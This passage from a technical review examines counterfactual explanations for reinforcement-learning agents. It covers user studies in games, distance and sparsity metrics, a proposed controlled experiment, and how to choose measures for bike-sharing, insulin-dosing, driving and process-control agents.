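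The explanation comes from watching the two policies side by side. A Lunar Lander agent with a return of 50 started slowly, fell quickly in the second half and landed near the right-hand flag. The counterfactual policy with a target return of 100 descended evenly and landed between the flags, while the one with a target of 0 fell freely and landed outside them. These descriptions cover only a few landings, and other policies with the same returns might fly differently.

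### From returns to behaviours

A return combines everything the agent does, so a target return doesn't let the user ask about one habit, such as driving too close to other cars. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose replacing the return with a *behaviour measure* m(π), a number that shows how strongly a policy exhibits a behaviour. For tailgating, it could be the average probability that the agent doesn't slow down, taken over recorded scenes with a car close ahead. COUNTERPOL's objective then becomes

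|m(π) − m*| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where m* is the desired level of the behaviour. A request to lower tailgating from 0.7 to 0.1 is easier to interpret than a target return, and the policy should change mainly in the scenes that the measure covers. The explanation could then be sparse in a useful sense, with large changes in a few kinds of situation and almost none elsewhere.

Rachum and colleagues haven't implemented this version. They note that k would still need tuning, that several policies may be equally close, and that choosing the scenes is difficult. For example, a measure of overtaking that uses scenes with a 20-metre gap may miss a policy that overtakes at 10 metres.

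Computing m needs no further runs of the agent, because m depends only on action probabilities in a fixed set of scenes. But the KL term also needs a set of states, which COUNTERPOL takes from new runs, so their claim that the new version needs no further runs is true only of m. A designer could use recorded states instead, provided they cover much more than the scenes in m. Otherwise nothing would keep the policy close to the original in the rest of its driving.

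Using only a few scenes creates another risk. Rachum and colleagues' example collision measure uses six hand-picked scenes, each ending in a crash within two steps. A search could bring this measure close to zero by changing the agent's actions in those six scenes alone. This would add almost nothing to the KL divergence, but the car would still crash in similar situations. Measuring the behaviour again in scenes the search didn't use would reveal this.

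## Do people find closer and sparser counterfactuals more useful?

Researchers look for small, sparse changes because they expect people to learn more from them. Several studies show that counterfactuals can help people understand an RL agent, but none of the RL studies below varied distance or sparsity on its own. They compared whole methods with each other or with no explanation. The most direct evidence about distance comes from a study of a simple predictive model.

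### Spotting a flawed agent

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who weren't machine-learning experts to identify which of two *Space Invaders* agents was faulty. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship, but the two agents' scores were almost equal. Participants played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent they thought was faulty and which of four kinds of object it couldn't see. They studied ten counterfactuals for each agent and noted what the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own notes and answered the same two questions again.

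Half of the participants saw frames from the generative method. The other half saw recorded frames where the agent had acted differently, each the closest such frame in the agent's latent space.

| Answer | Generated frames: before | Generated frames: after | Recorded frames: before | Recorded frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the faulty agent | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
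| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Also identified the flaw | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

The improvement with generated frames is statistically significant. The paper gives two p-values, 0.0011 and 10⁻⁹, both from a chi-square test, which isn't designed for repeated answers from the same people. A paired test on the same counts gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.02, depending on which individuals changed their answers. The paper also reports a significant improvement with recorded frames, although fewer people chose correctly afterwards. That result probably reflects the rise in "can't tell" answers.

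Olson and colleagues attribute the difference to closeness. The generated frames stayed close to the original, while the recorded frames sometimes showed a very different moment of the game. The generated frames were less realistic, however. In a separate test, 30 people rated realism from 1 to 6 and gave the generated frames 4.0 on average, compared with 5.0 for real frames.

However, the methods differed in more than distance and sparsity, so their effects can't be separated. The researchers also chose the alternative action differently, using the one that needed the largest latent change for generated frames and the smallest for recorded frames. The closest generated frames often looked unchanged, so a counterfactual can be too close to be useful, at least when people have to spot the difference in an image.

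### Recognising strategies in *Pac-Man*

Huber and colleagues tested whether people could identify the goals of three *Pac-Man* agents. One agent pursued blue ghosts, one pursued power pills and one tried to stay alive. The analysis covered 81 people, who all saw five important moments from each agent's games and the action it took in each. Of these, 30 saw nothing else, 28 also saw counterfactuals from the older method of Olson and colleagues, and 23 also saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL. For each agent, participants chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy.

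People recognised an average of 0.80 out of three strategies without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. In one-tailed Mann–Whitney tests, which compare the ranks of two groups' scores, people using GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than those without counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and those using the older method (p = 0.038). Huber and colleagues write that the older method also helped, but they tested only whether people did worse with it than without counterfactuals (p = 0.953). Reversing the test gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is weak evidence for a result they hadn't predicted.

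Exclusions may have inflated the scores of the counterfactual groups. The researchers removed people who never looked at a counterfactual, a rule that couldn't apply to the group without counterfactuals. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven of its 30 participants and the group without counterfactuals lost none, so the remaining GANterfactual-RL participants may have been more attentive.

In a second task, people chose which agent should play on their behalf if the goal was to score more points or to survive longer. Counterfactuals made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game, because people often assume that surviving longer earns a higher score, although hunting blue ghosts can earn more points.

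GANterfactual-RL's frames were closer and sparser than those of the older method, but they also led the agent to the intended action about twice as often. A frame captioned "go left" can mislead people if the agent would go right, however small the change is. This higher validity alone could therefore explain the difference between the two methods.

### Predicting actions and finding the cause of a failure

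Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER, which searches through sequences of actions, with GANterfactual-RL in the dragon-shooting game. After attention checks, 63 people remained in the RACCER group and 58 in the other. Participants studied two agents, one that walked around walls to save costs and one that chopped through them to save time. For each agent, they saw ten states with two counterfactuals each, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations.

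The RACCER group predicted 76.2% of the actions correctly and the other group 70.9% (one-tailed Mann–Whitney test, p = 0.0185). Participants were also asked which agent they would choose to save costs or time. The RACCER group got 53% of these answers right and the other group 59%, but this difference wasn't significant, and guessing would give 50%.

The study lacked a third group that saw no counterfactuals, so it can't show whether either method helped people predict. It also can't isolate the effect of distance or sparsity, because RACCER's counterfactuals changed fewer features but were also always valid and took few steps to reach.

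*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* compares people who saw counterfactuals with people who did not. Its 70 participants watched agents fail to make coffee in a game world where the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For each snapshot, 37 participants also saw a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. This group identified the cause from 16 possible answers in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for the other participants (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.00001), and took no longer.

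This large effect may be weak evidence of how well people understood the policy. The researchers had deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging world, so the generated picture probably resembled the scene before they altered it. People could find the cause just by comparing the two pictures. The study didn't vary the size of the change or the number of changed features.

### Liking, understanding and predicting

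Explanations that people like don't always help them understand or predict the agent:

| Study | Liking | Understanding | Predicting or choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | Everyone in both groups called the explanations useful | Better with generated frames, not with recorded ones | Not tested |
| *Pac-Man* | Lower with the older method than with no counterfactuals | Best with GANterfactual-RL | No clear difference in choosing an agent |
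| Dragon game | RACCER rated more useful, detailed and complete | Tested through prediction and choice | Slightly better prediction, no clear difference in choice |
| Coffee making | Higher satisfaction and trust with counterfactuals | Better at finding the cause | Not tested |

In the *Space Invaders* study, people found the recorded frames useful even though fewer of them chose the faulty agent afterwards. In the *Pac-Man* study, participants rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with the older method (p = 0.004). GANterfactual-RL gave people the best understanding but didn't make them more satisfied than having no counterfactuals. The p-value of 0.996 for that comparison suggests that they were less satisfied. Some participants complained about visual errors in the generated frames.

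Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings measure users' opinions, not whether an explanation works for a given problem. They call for measures based on what people do, such as debugging an agent or working with it. But task performance needs careful interpretation too. Olson and colleagues avoided prediction tasks because, in earlier work, people with explanations sometimes predicted an agent's actions worse than chance. Agents can succeed in ways that people don't expect, so someone might understand what an agent pays attention to and still fail to predict its next move.

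### Closest against plausible

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) is the study that comes closest to testing distance alone. It asked 100 people to feed a group of aliens with a mixture of five plants, and the group grew or shrank depending on how good the mixture was. After every two choices, participants learned which mixtures would have worked better. Some participants saw the closest better mixture, while the others saw only mixtures from the model's training data, a common way to make counterfactuals plausible.

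Kuhl and colleagues found that people learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from the plausible ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because plausible counterfactuals would show people what the data looked like. The two groups' ratings of the experience didn't differ, so a survey alone would not have shown the effect.

All participants faced the same task and the same model, so this is better evidence about distance than the comparisons of RL methods. The plausibility requirement meant little in this world, because any mixture of plants was possible and the researchers had removed some mixtures from the training data to make the two kinds of counterfactual differ. One group therefore received larger changes that were not much more realistic. However, the number of changed plants may also have differed between the groups. In a real environment, a plausible counterfactual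 could keep people from learning about states that never occur.

### Which changes people prefer

For sparsity, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes a series of studies that varied the median number of changed features. People rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. The ratings don't show whether people learned more from the extra changes. The best number probably depends on the type of data, because people can group several related changes into one.

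Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested distance with invented loan applications. In a pilot study, 20 people each considered 20 rejected applications and chose between two sets of changes that would get the loan approved. One set was closer by plain proximity (L1 distance scaled by each feature's range). The other was closer by weighted proximity:

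Σ wⱼ · |x'ⱼ − xⱼ| / rangeⱼ

The weight wⱼ stands for how hard feature j is to change. In the pilot, the researchers set the weights themselves. People chose the option with the better plain proximity in 63.81% of cases and the sparser option in about 69%.

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that proximity and sparsity don't capture preferences well enough. But random choices would match proximity 50% of the time, and the 63.81% could understate how often proximity predicts choices in general, because the researchers used only pairs on which the two distances disagreed. The pilot is also evidence against the researchers' own weights, since people mostly chose the option that those weights ranked lower. For example, some participants said they would rather change jobs than borrow less, while the weights implied the reverse.

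In the first session of the main study, 41 participants each compared 25 pairs of options. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate personal weights for how willing each participant was to change each feature. In a second session, participants chose options that were closer by their own weights over options that were closer by plain proximity 80.2% of the time. Participants also had limits on what they would change. One ruled out any income rise above 20% because it would require a new job. Rounding the numbers made no difference to participants' choices.

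The researchers combined these findings in a two-stage model:

1. Discard every option that changes a feature by more than the person would accept.
2. Of the remaining options, predict that the person will choose the one with the smallest personally weighted distance.

The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.37%). Of 369 scenarios, the researchers kept only those in which both options turned out to be acceptable, so this result tests the second stage but not the first. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also fit this group too closely, because they used the same data to design it.

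### Do standard metrics match people's ratings?

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven automatic metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. The participants rated the counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The counterfactuals came from three classifiers, which predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, whether a patient has heart disease and what a person's obesity level is.

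| Dataset | Metrics with the clearest correlations | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Number of changes, L1 distance, distance to training data, diversity of changed features | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | None significant | – |
| All three, average rating | Trust score | 0.31 |

The trust score is high when a counterfactual lies closer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. Completeness measures how many of the model's most important features the counterfactual changes. In all three datasets, L1 distance and the number of changes each had a correlation smaller than 0.1 with the average rating.

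Liedeker and colleagues may have the mushroom result backwards when they read it as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower scores were better, and the paper doesn't mention reversing them. The printed averages suggest that the scores weren't reversed. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which makes sense if people found the explanations mostly clear but would be surprising if 1 were the worst score. If the correlations also use unreversed scores, people who judged mushrooms preferred more and larger changes, and the obesity and trust-score results reverse too.

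Combining the metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of model, and on average each kind predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean. However, each dataset had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, enough to reliably detect a strong relationship but not a weak one. All 85 counterfactuals also came from one method that already favours small changes, so they may not have varied enough in distance to show its effect. The study is good evidence against using these metrics in place of people's ratings, but weaker evidence that distance and sparsity don't matter to people.

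### Do results from credit decisions apply to agents?

A loan applicant has to make the change herself, so she cares about the effort it takes. Someone watching a *Pac-Man* agent doesn't have to move the ghosts, so a good counterfactual for the viewer shows what the agent responds to, and a change that is impossible to bring about may show this very well. Choudhury and colleagues asked people which option they would rather act on, not which one taught them more about the model.

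The tasks also differ in scale. The loan study used five familiar features and one decision at a time, while an agent makes a long series of decisions and its state may be an image. An applicant may need only one explanation for her own case, but someone supervising an agent has to generalise from a few explained states to many new ones.

Some of the results may still apply to agents. In both settings people have to compare two situations, and many changes are hard to keep track of, whether they are to a loan application or a road scene. The alien-feeding task also resembles learning about an agent, because people made repeated choices and had to work out a hidden rule. Some users of agents do have to act on the explanation. If a warehouse robot ignores a pallet because of its colour, as in an example from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, a worker will care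 whether repainting the pallet is easier than moving it.

The finding most likely to transfer is that people disagree about which changes are large, but the specific weights and percentages probably won't transfer. The studies with RL agents are also limited because all four used simple games, and a result from *Pac-Man* may not hold for an agent that drives a car.

### An experiment that isolates the trade-off

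To separate distance from sparsity, researchers would have to show every group the same agent, the same original states and the same alternative action, and vary only the size of the change or the number of changed features. A small driving simulator with about ten features would suit this better than a video game, because the researchers could control each feature exactly. If they scale the features so that one unit is a typical variation, four groups are enough:

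| Group | Features changed | Change in each | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one feature | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large, one feature | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Small, four features | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Large, four features | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of distance when one feature changes. Comparing the first and third shows the effect of sparsity at equal L1 distance, and comparing the first and fourth shows it at equal L2 distance. The design needs both sparsity comparisons because a one-feature change can't have the same L1 and L2 distances as a four-feature change. A fifth group without counterfactuals would show whether any of the counterfactuals help.

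Every counterfactual would have to be valid and possible in the simulator. The output change should also be similar in all four groups, for instance with a braking probability between 60% and 70%. Otherwise, larger input changes would tend to come with clearer decisions, and the clarity might affect how much people learn, instead of the distance. The researchers would keep only states for which all four versions exist. They would also make sure that each feature changes equally often in every group, because a change in the gap to the next car may be easier to understand than a change in road friction.

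Participants would rate the explanations, name the features that matter to the agent and predict its actions in new states. Some of the new states should be near the point where the agent's decision changes and others far from it, since close counterfactuals may help mainly with predictions near that point.

The study would have to be larger than the earlier ones. If the effect were as large as RACCER's advantage in prediction, each group would need roughly 110 people for an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test. RACCER's advantage came from several differences at once, so the effect of distance or sparsity alone is probably smaller. Detecting an effect half as large would require about 440 people per group.

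## Which distance and sparsity measures suit which application?

Until someone runs such an experiment, designers have to infer suitable measures from what the user needs to know. The choice of measures can determine which method looks best, as it does in the bike-sharing study by Gajcin and colleagues.

### Four methods for one bike-sharing agent

For this study, the researchers built EARL, a Python library that runs several counterfactual methods on the same agent. The agent moves up to ten bikes at a time around the five-station network. The 38 features include each station's bikes, capacity and shortages, the weather and the type of day.

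Out of 306 recorded states, the researchers picked 100 in which the choice of action mattered most. For each one they looked for a counterfactual with any different action, using four methods:

- *GANterfactual-RL*, which they adapted from images to lists of features.
- *RACCER*, the tree search over action sequences.
- *RACCER-Advance*, which uses the genetic algorithm NSGA-II to search over the agent's next actions.
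- *RACCER-Rewind*, which uses NSGA-II to search over the agent's past actions. It can therefore answer questions about the past, which the original RACCER can't.

| Measure | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with an answer | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Proximity | 0.567 | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.560 |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
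| Features changed, out of 38 | 26 | 12 | 22 | 23 |
| Plausible answers | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Seconds per counterfactual | 0.0007 | 191 | 35 | 71 |

The methods' proximity scores differ by at most 0.01. Gajcin and colleagues write that RACCER did slightly better than the others, but RACCER has the lowest score in their table, which marks higher scores as better.

RACCER changed fewer than half as many features as GANterfactual-RL, at almost the same total distance. If the scores use the same L1 scale, each feature that RACCER changed therefore moved a little over twice as far on average, whether a higher proximity score means a smaller or a larger distance.

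It is unclear what a proximity of 0.557 means in bikes or docks. If each change counted as a share of the feature's range, changing 31% of the features could not lower proximity below 0.69, so the researchers probably scaled the features in some other way. Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower sparsity score is better. Huber and colleagues report the share of values that stay the same. Gajcin and Dusparic describe RACCER's sparsity score in the same way, but their formula gives the share that changed.

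The 82% plausibility for GANterfactual-RL may be too high. The three rules only compare each station's numbers with its capacity, so a state with more bikes than the whole fleet would pass if no station were over capacity. The study also does not report validity separately. In RACCER's earlier grid tests, only about half of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals led to the requested action, although this study accepted any different action.

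Which method is fastest overall depends on how many questions users ask. GANterfactual-RL first needed 50,000 seconds of training, which is about 14 hours, not the 16 stated in the text. Including training, it uses less total computing time than RACCER-Advance after about 1,400 questions and less than RACCER after about 260. A team that reviews a few incidents a week has little reason to train it. A live display might need its speed, but would have to filter out the impossible states.

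### A selection procedure

A designer can choose the measures in six steps:

1. *Name the user's question.* "Why this action?", "why not that one?" and "what should have happened?" need different searches. If the user already has an alternative in mind, simulating it may be enough, and no distance is needed.
2. *List the features that can change, with their units.* Group features that describe one thing, such as a car's position and speed. Let the simulator compute whatever follows from a change.
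3. *Choose the smallest output change that matters.* State it in terms the user knows, such as metres, missing bikes or minutes of low blood glucose.
4. *Choose feature distance or step distance.* Use step distance if the user has to act on the answer, and feature distance if the user wants to know what the agent responds to.
5. *Set a limit on changes.* Start at one change and raise the limit until the search finds a valid counterfactual.
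6. *Rerun the search with a second distance.* Keep everything else fixed, and report how many explanations now name different features.

The explanations depend on the designer's choice of distance. Suppose the agent sends bikes to station S4, which has 20 docks. It would have sent them elsewhere if S4 had held 6 more bikes, or if S3, which has 40 docks, had held 8 fewer. The change at S4 is smaller in bikes (6 against 8), but the change at S3 is smaller as a share of capacity (0.20 against 0.30), so the two measures lead to explanations that name different stations.

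If this happened in 3 of 100 states, the designer could keep the simpler distance measure. If it happened in 30, showing both counterfactuals would be safer, because neither station is the only reason for the decision.

### Choices for four applications

The table shows the procedure applied to four users. "Inferred" marks a choice based on reasoning about the task rather than on a published system.

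| Application | Choice | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing a grid agent: output | Any different action | Unexpected switches can reveal faults | Elashkin and Grumberg |
| Distance | One per square moved or label changed | An exact search can find every nearest state | Elashkin and Grumberg |
| Limit | Stop at the first distance where the action changes | All ties matter to a developer | Elashkin and Grumberg |
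| Second distance | Count turns when the agent's direction changes | Facing backwards takes two turns | Inferred |
| Clinician reviewing insulin doses: output | More time at 90–140 mg/dL and none below 70 | A higher total reward can hide a dangerous low | Ranges from Dong and colleagues, rule inferred |
| Distance | Units of insulin added or removed | The amount of insulin affects safety | Inferred |
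| Limit | Prescribed doses stay fixed | The search shouldn't override a prescription | Dong and colleagues |
| Second distance | Change relative to the original dose | It shows whether small doses matter | Dong and colleagues |
| Engineer reviewing a driving agent: output | A named alternative action | Engineers ask "why not brake?" | PDCF |
| Distance | Vehicle positions and speeds, each scaled | Metres and metres per second aren't comparable | Features from PDCF, scaling inferred |
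| Limit | Two vehicles | A lane change can depend on two lanes | Inferred |
| Second distance | Time to collision | It combines gap and speed in one unit | Measure from PDCF, use as a distance inferred |
| Operator moving bikes: output | A different destination, or one fewer missing bike | One more bike in the van is hardly a new decision | Inferred |
| Distance | Number of steps | The operator can act on the answer | Gajcin and colleagues |
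| Limit | Two transfers | Demand may change during a longer plan | Inferred |
| Second distance | Bikes as a share of capacity | Six bikes matter more at a small station | Inferred |

The relative distance is about 1 whenever an insulin dose doubles. Raising a dose from 0.30 to 0.60 units therefore counts about the same as raising one from 0.03 to 0.06, although it adds ten times as much insulin. A clinician worried about an overdose needs to know how much insulin was added.

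Dong and colleagues illustrate their method with three alternative dose plans for one hour. One plan has the highest return and the smallest distance and keeps to the prescribed dose, so choosing among the three is easy. But insulin keeps acting for hours, so a clinician should also see simulated glucose levels after the hour ends.

The output change matters so much for the bike agent because of how its reward is calculated. Each missing bike lowers the reward by 100 points, but moving a bike lowers it by only 0.01. Sending six bikes instead of five therefore makes almost no difference to the reward unless the sixth prevents a shortage. Because the study accepted any different action, some of its counterfactuals may show only a switch between actions with nearly equal rewards.

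Step distance is also unsuitable for questions about the weather. No transfer of bikes changes the weather, so RACCER can't find the nearest state in which rain alone would have changed the decision. An operator who wants to know this needs feature distance and a simulator that recomputes demand for a rainy day.

### Published driving cases

Distance and sparsity favour different methods when comparing GANterfactual-RL with PDCF, which searches on a simpler copy of the driving agent. For the PPO agent at the roundabout, GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals changed every pixel, but by an average of only 0.006. PDCF's changed 0.43% of pixels, with an average change of 0.312. Lower values are better on both measures, so GANterfactual-RL did much better on distance but much worse on sparsity.

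An engineer can't tell from either number how many vehicles moved. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* gives an example where an agent chose to speed up. To make the agent move left instead, the search brought the car ahead closer. To make it slow down, the search placed one car behind it and another in front. The vehicle count would be one for the first change and two for the second, which is easier to understand than a share of pixels.

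The same researchers also convert counterfactuals to *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their speed. For example, if the gap is 30 metres and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 6 seconds. In one scene, the A2C agent changed lanes only when the time to collision with the car ahead was extremely short, while the DQN agent kept a larger margin. The researchers suggest giving future rewards more weight when training A2C, so that it reacts earlier.

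Time to collision is a useful second distance because it has the same meaning for every agent. But it becomes infinite when the car ahead isn't getting closer, so a search would do better to use its inverse, which is then zero. Time to collision also doesn't show whether a difference came from the gap or the speed.

The researchers then fitted a decision tree to these times to get simple rules. The two rules they print for the PPO agent can contradict each other. If the times to the vehicles on the left, ahead and on the right are 5, 4 and 3, the action is to move right under one rule and left under the other. The branches of a decision tree can't overlap, so the printed rules probably leave out some conditions. Engineers should test such rules on new scenes before relying on them.

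Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, keep changes local in another way. They use a saliency map to give each pixel a score m between 0 and 1, and penalise

Σ |s'ⱼ − sⱼ| · (1 − mⱼ)

The penalty is a weighted L1 distance that steers changes towards the parts of the image that the saliency map marks as important. Changing a pixel by 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty if its saliency is 0.9, but 0.45 if its saliency is 0.1. The network also addresses two weaknesses of GANterfactual-RL by generating all four frames that the agent takes as input and by training on the agent's own action probabilities.

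But if the saliency map misses a pedestrian who affects the agent's decision, the penalty discourages the search from changing that pedestrian. An engineer could rerun the search with a second distance that omits the saliency weights, to see whether the explanation depends on the map.

An engineer may want to know which past event taught a self-driving car to prefer one action over another. *D'BEAST* (2026) describes a suitable method, which replays an agent's training without a recorded bad experience and measures how the gap between the values of two actions changes. Because this method changes the training log rather than the current scene, feature distance and step distance don't apply, but the number of removed events can measure sparsity.

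### Process control and energy

In process control, users often know which alternative they want to examine. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent that sets the voltages of two pumps to control the water levels in four connected tanks. A user can ask about a specific voltage, a different style of control or a different policy, such as a simple on-off controller. A language model translates the question, and the system simulates the result without minimising distance or sparsity.

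For a request such as "more conservative", the system smooths the original actions with a factor α:

new action = previous new action + α · (original action − previous new action)

Suppose the original voltages were 2, 6, 6 and 6. With α = 0.3, they become 2, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6. Three of the four actions have changed, but the user can describe the difference in one phrase, so L0 is as misleading here as it was in the example of braking slightly harder throughout.

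In one test, the agent briefly moved one tank's level away from its target, and the user asked about doing the opposite. The opposite behaviour reduced this deviation but increased the deviation in the other controlled tank and worsened overall control. This comparison explains the agent's choice without any search, but users have to think of the right alternative themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions could start from a desired outcome instead.

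For energy, *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) describes a search that combines the desired outcome, closeness to the original input and diversity among the answers, and also considers sparsity. The search explains a machine-learning model rather than an RL agent, so it is a precedent for choosing these aims but not for using step distance. If an agent controlled the grid over time, an engineer would also need to know whether its actions could reach the proposed state.

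### Who should set the weights?

Gajcin and Dusparic gave RACCER's three aims equal weight, but each aim's influence also depends on how it is scaled. RACCER divided the number of steps by a maximum of 20. With a maximum of 40, each step would count half as much, even with the same weights.

Giving users a slider for λ would not help much either. In PDCF, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.5 reduced validity for the A2C agent from 97% to 94% on the highway, but from 76% to 35% in *Pong*, a difference few users could predict. Dong and colleagues describe λ as the user's preferred weight, but it is part of the reward during training, so a doctor who wanted a different value would need a newly trained policy.

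A better arrangement is to divide the decisions by who knows most about them:

- The developer makes validity a hard requirement, scales the features and publishes both choices.
- A domain expert sets the limits, such as doses that must stay fixed or lanes a car can't enter.
- The user chooses among the remaining answers, or sets personal weights if they have to carry out the change.

Publishing these choices in advance, like publishing tie-breaking rules, leaves less room for selective reporting. If a language model translates "conservative" into α = 0.3, the user should see that number and be able to change it.

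### One counterfactual or several?

Gajcin and Dusparic argue for showing users several counterfactuals because their preferences differ. To avoid a crash, one user might prefer to slow down and another to change lanes. Some might accept more changes for a plan that is almost certain to work, while others would take a greater risk for a shorter plan. A single counterfactual can also suggest that the agent's decision had only one cause.

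The main argument against showing several counterfactuals is that people have to study each one. To limit mental effort in their user studies, Huber and colleagues showed one counterfactual per state, and Gajcin and Dusparic showed two for RACCER. Neither study varied the number, so they don't show how many are too many.

Searching for a Pareto front doesn't guarantee several counterfactuals to choose from. In the bike-sharing study, all four methods returned only one counterfactual per state, although two of them searched for a Pareto front with NSGA-II. A designer who wants variety should therefore require it explicitly, for instance by making the second counterfactual change different features from the first.

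The right number of counterfactuals probably depends on the user. A developer can work through every nearest counterfactual, because any one of them may reveal a bug. A clinician or operator might start with two that change different features, and ask for more if neither helps. For a driving agent with five actions, one counterfactual for each alternative action gives four. The bike agent has far too many actions for this, but an operator could get one counterfactual for each alternative destination, at most four.
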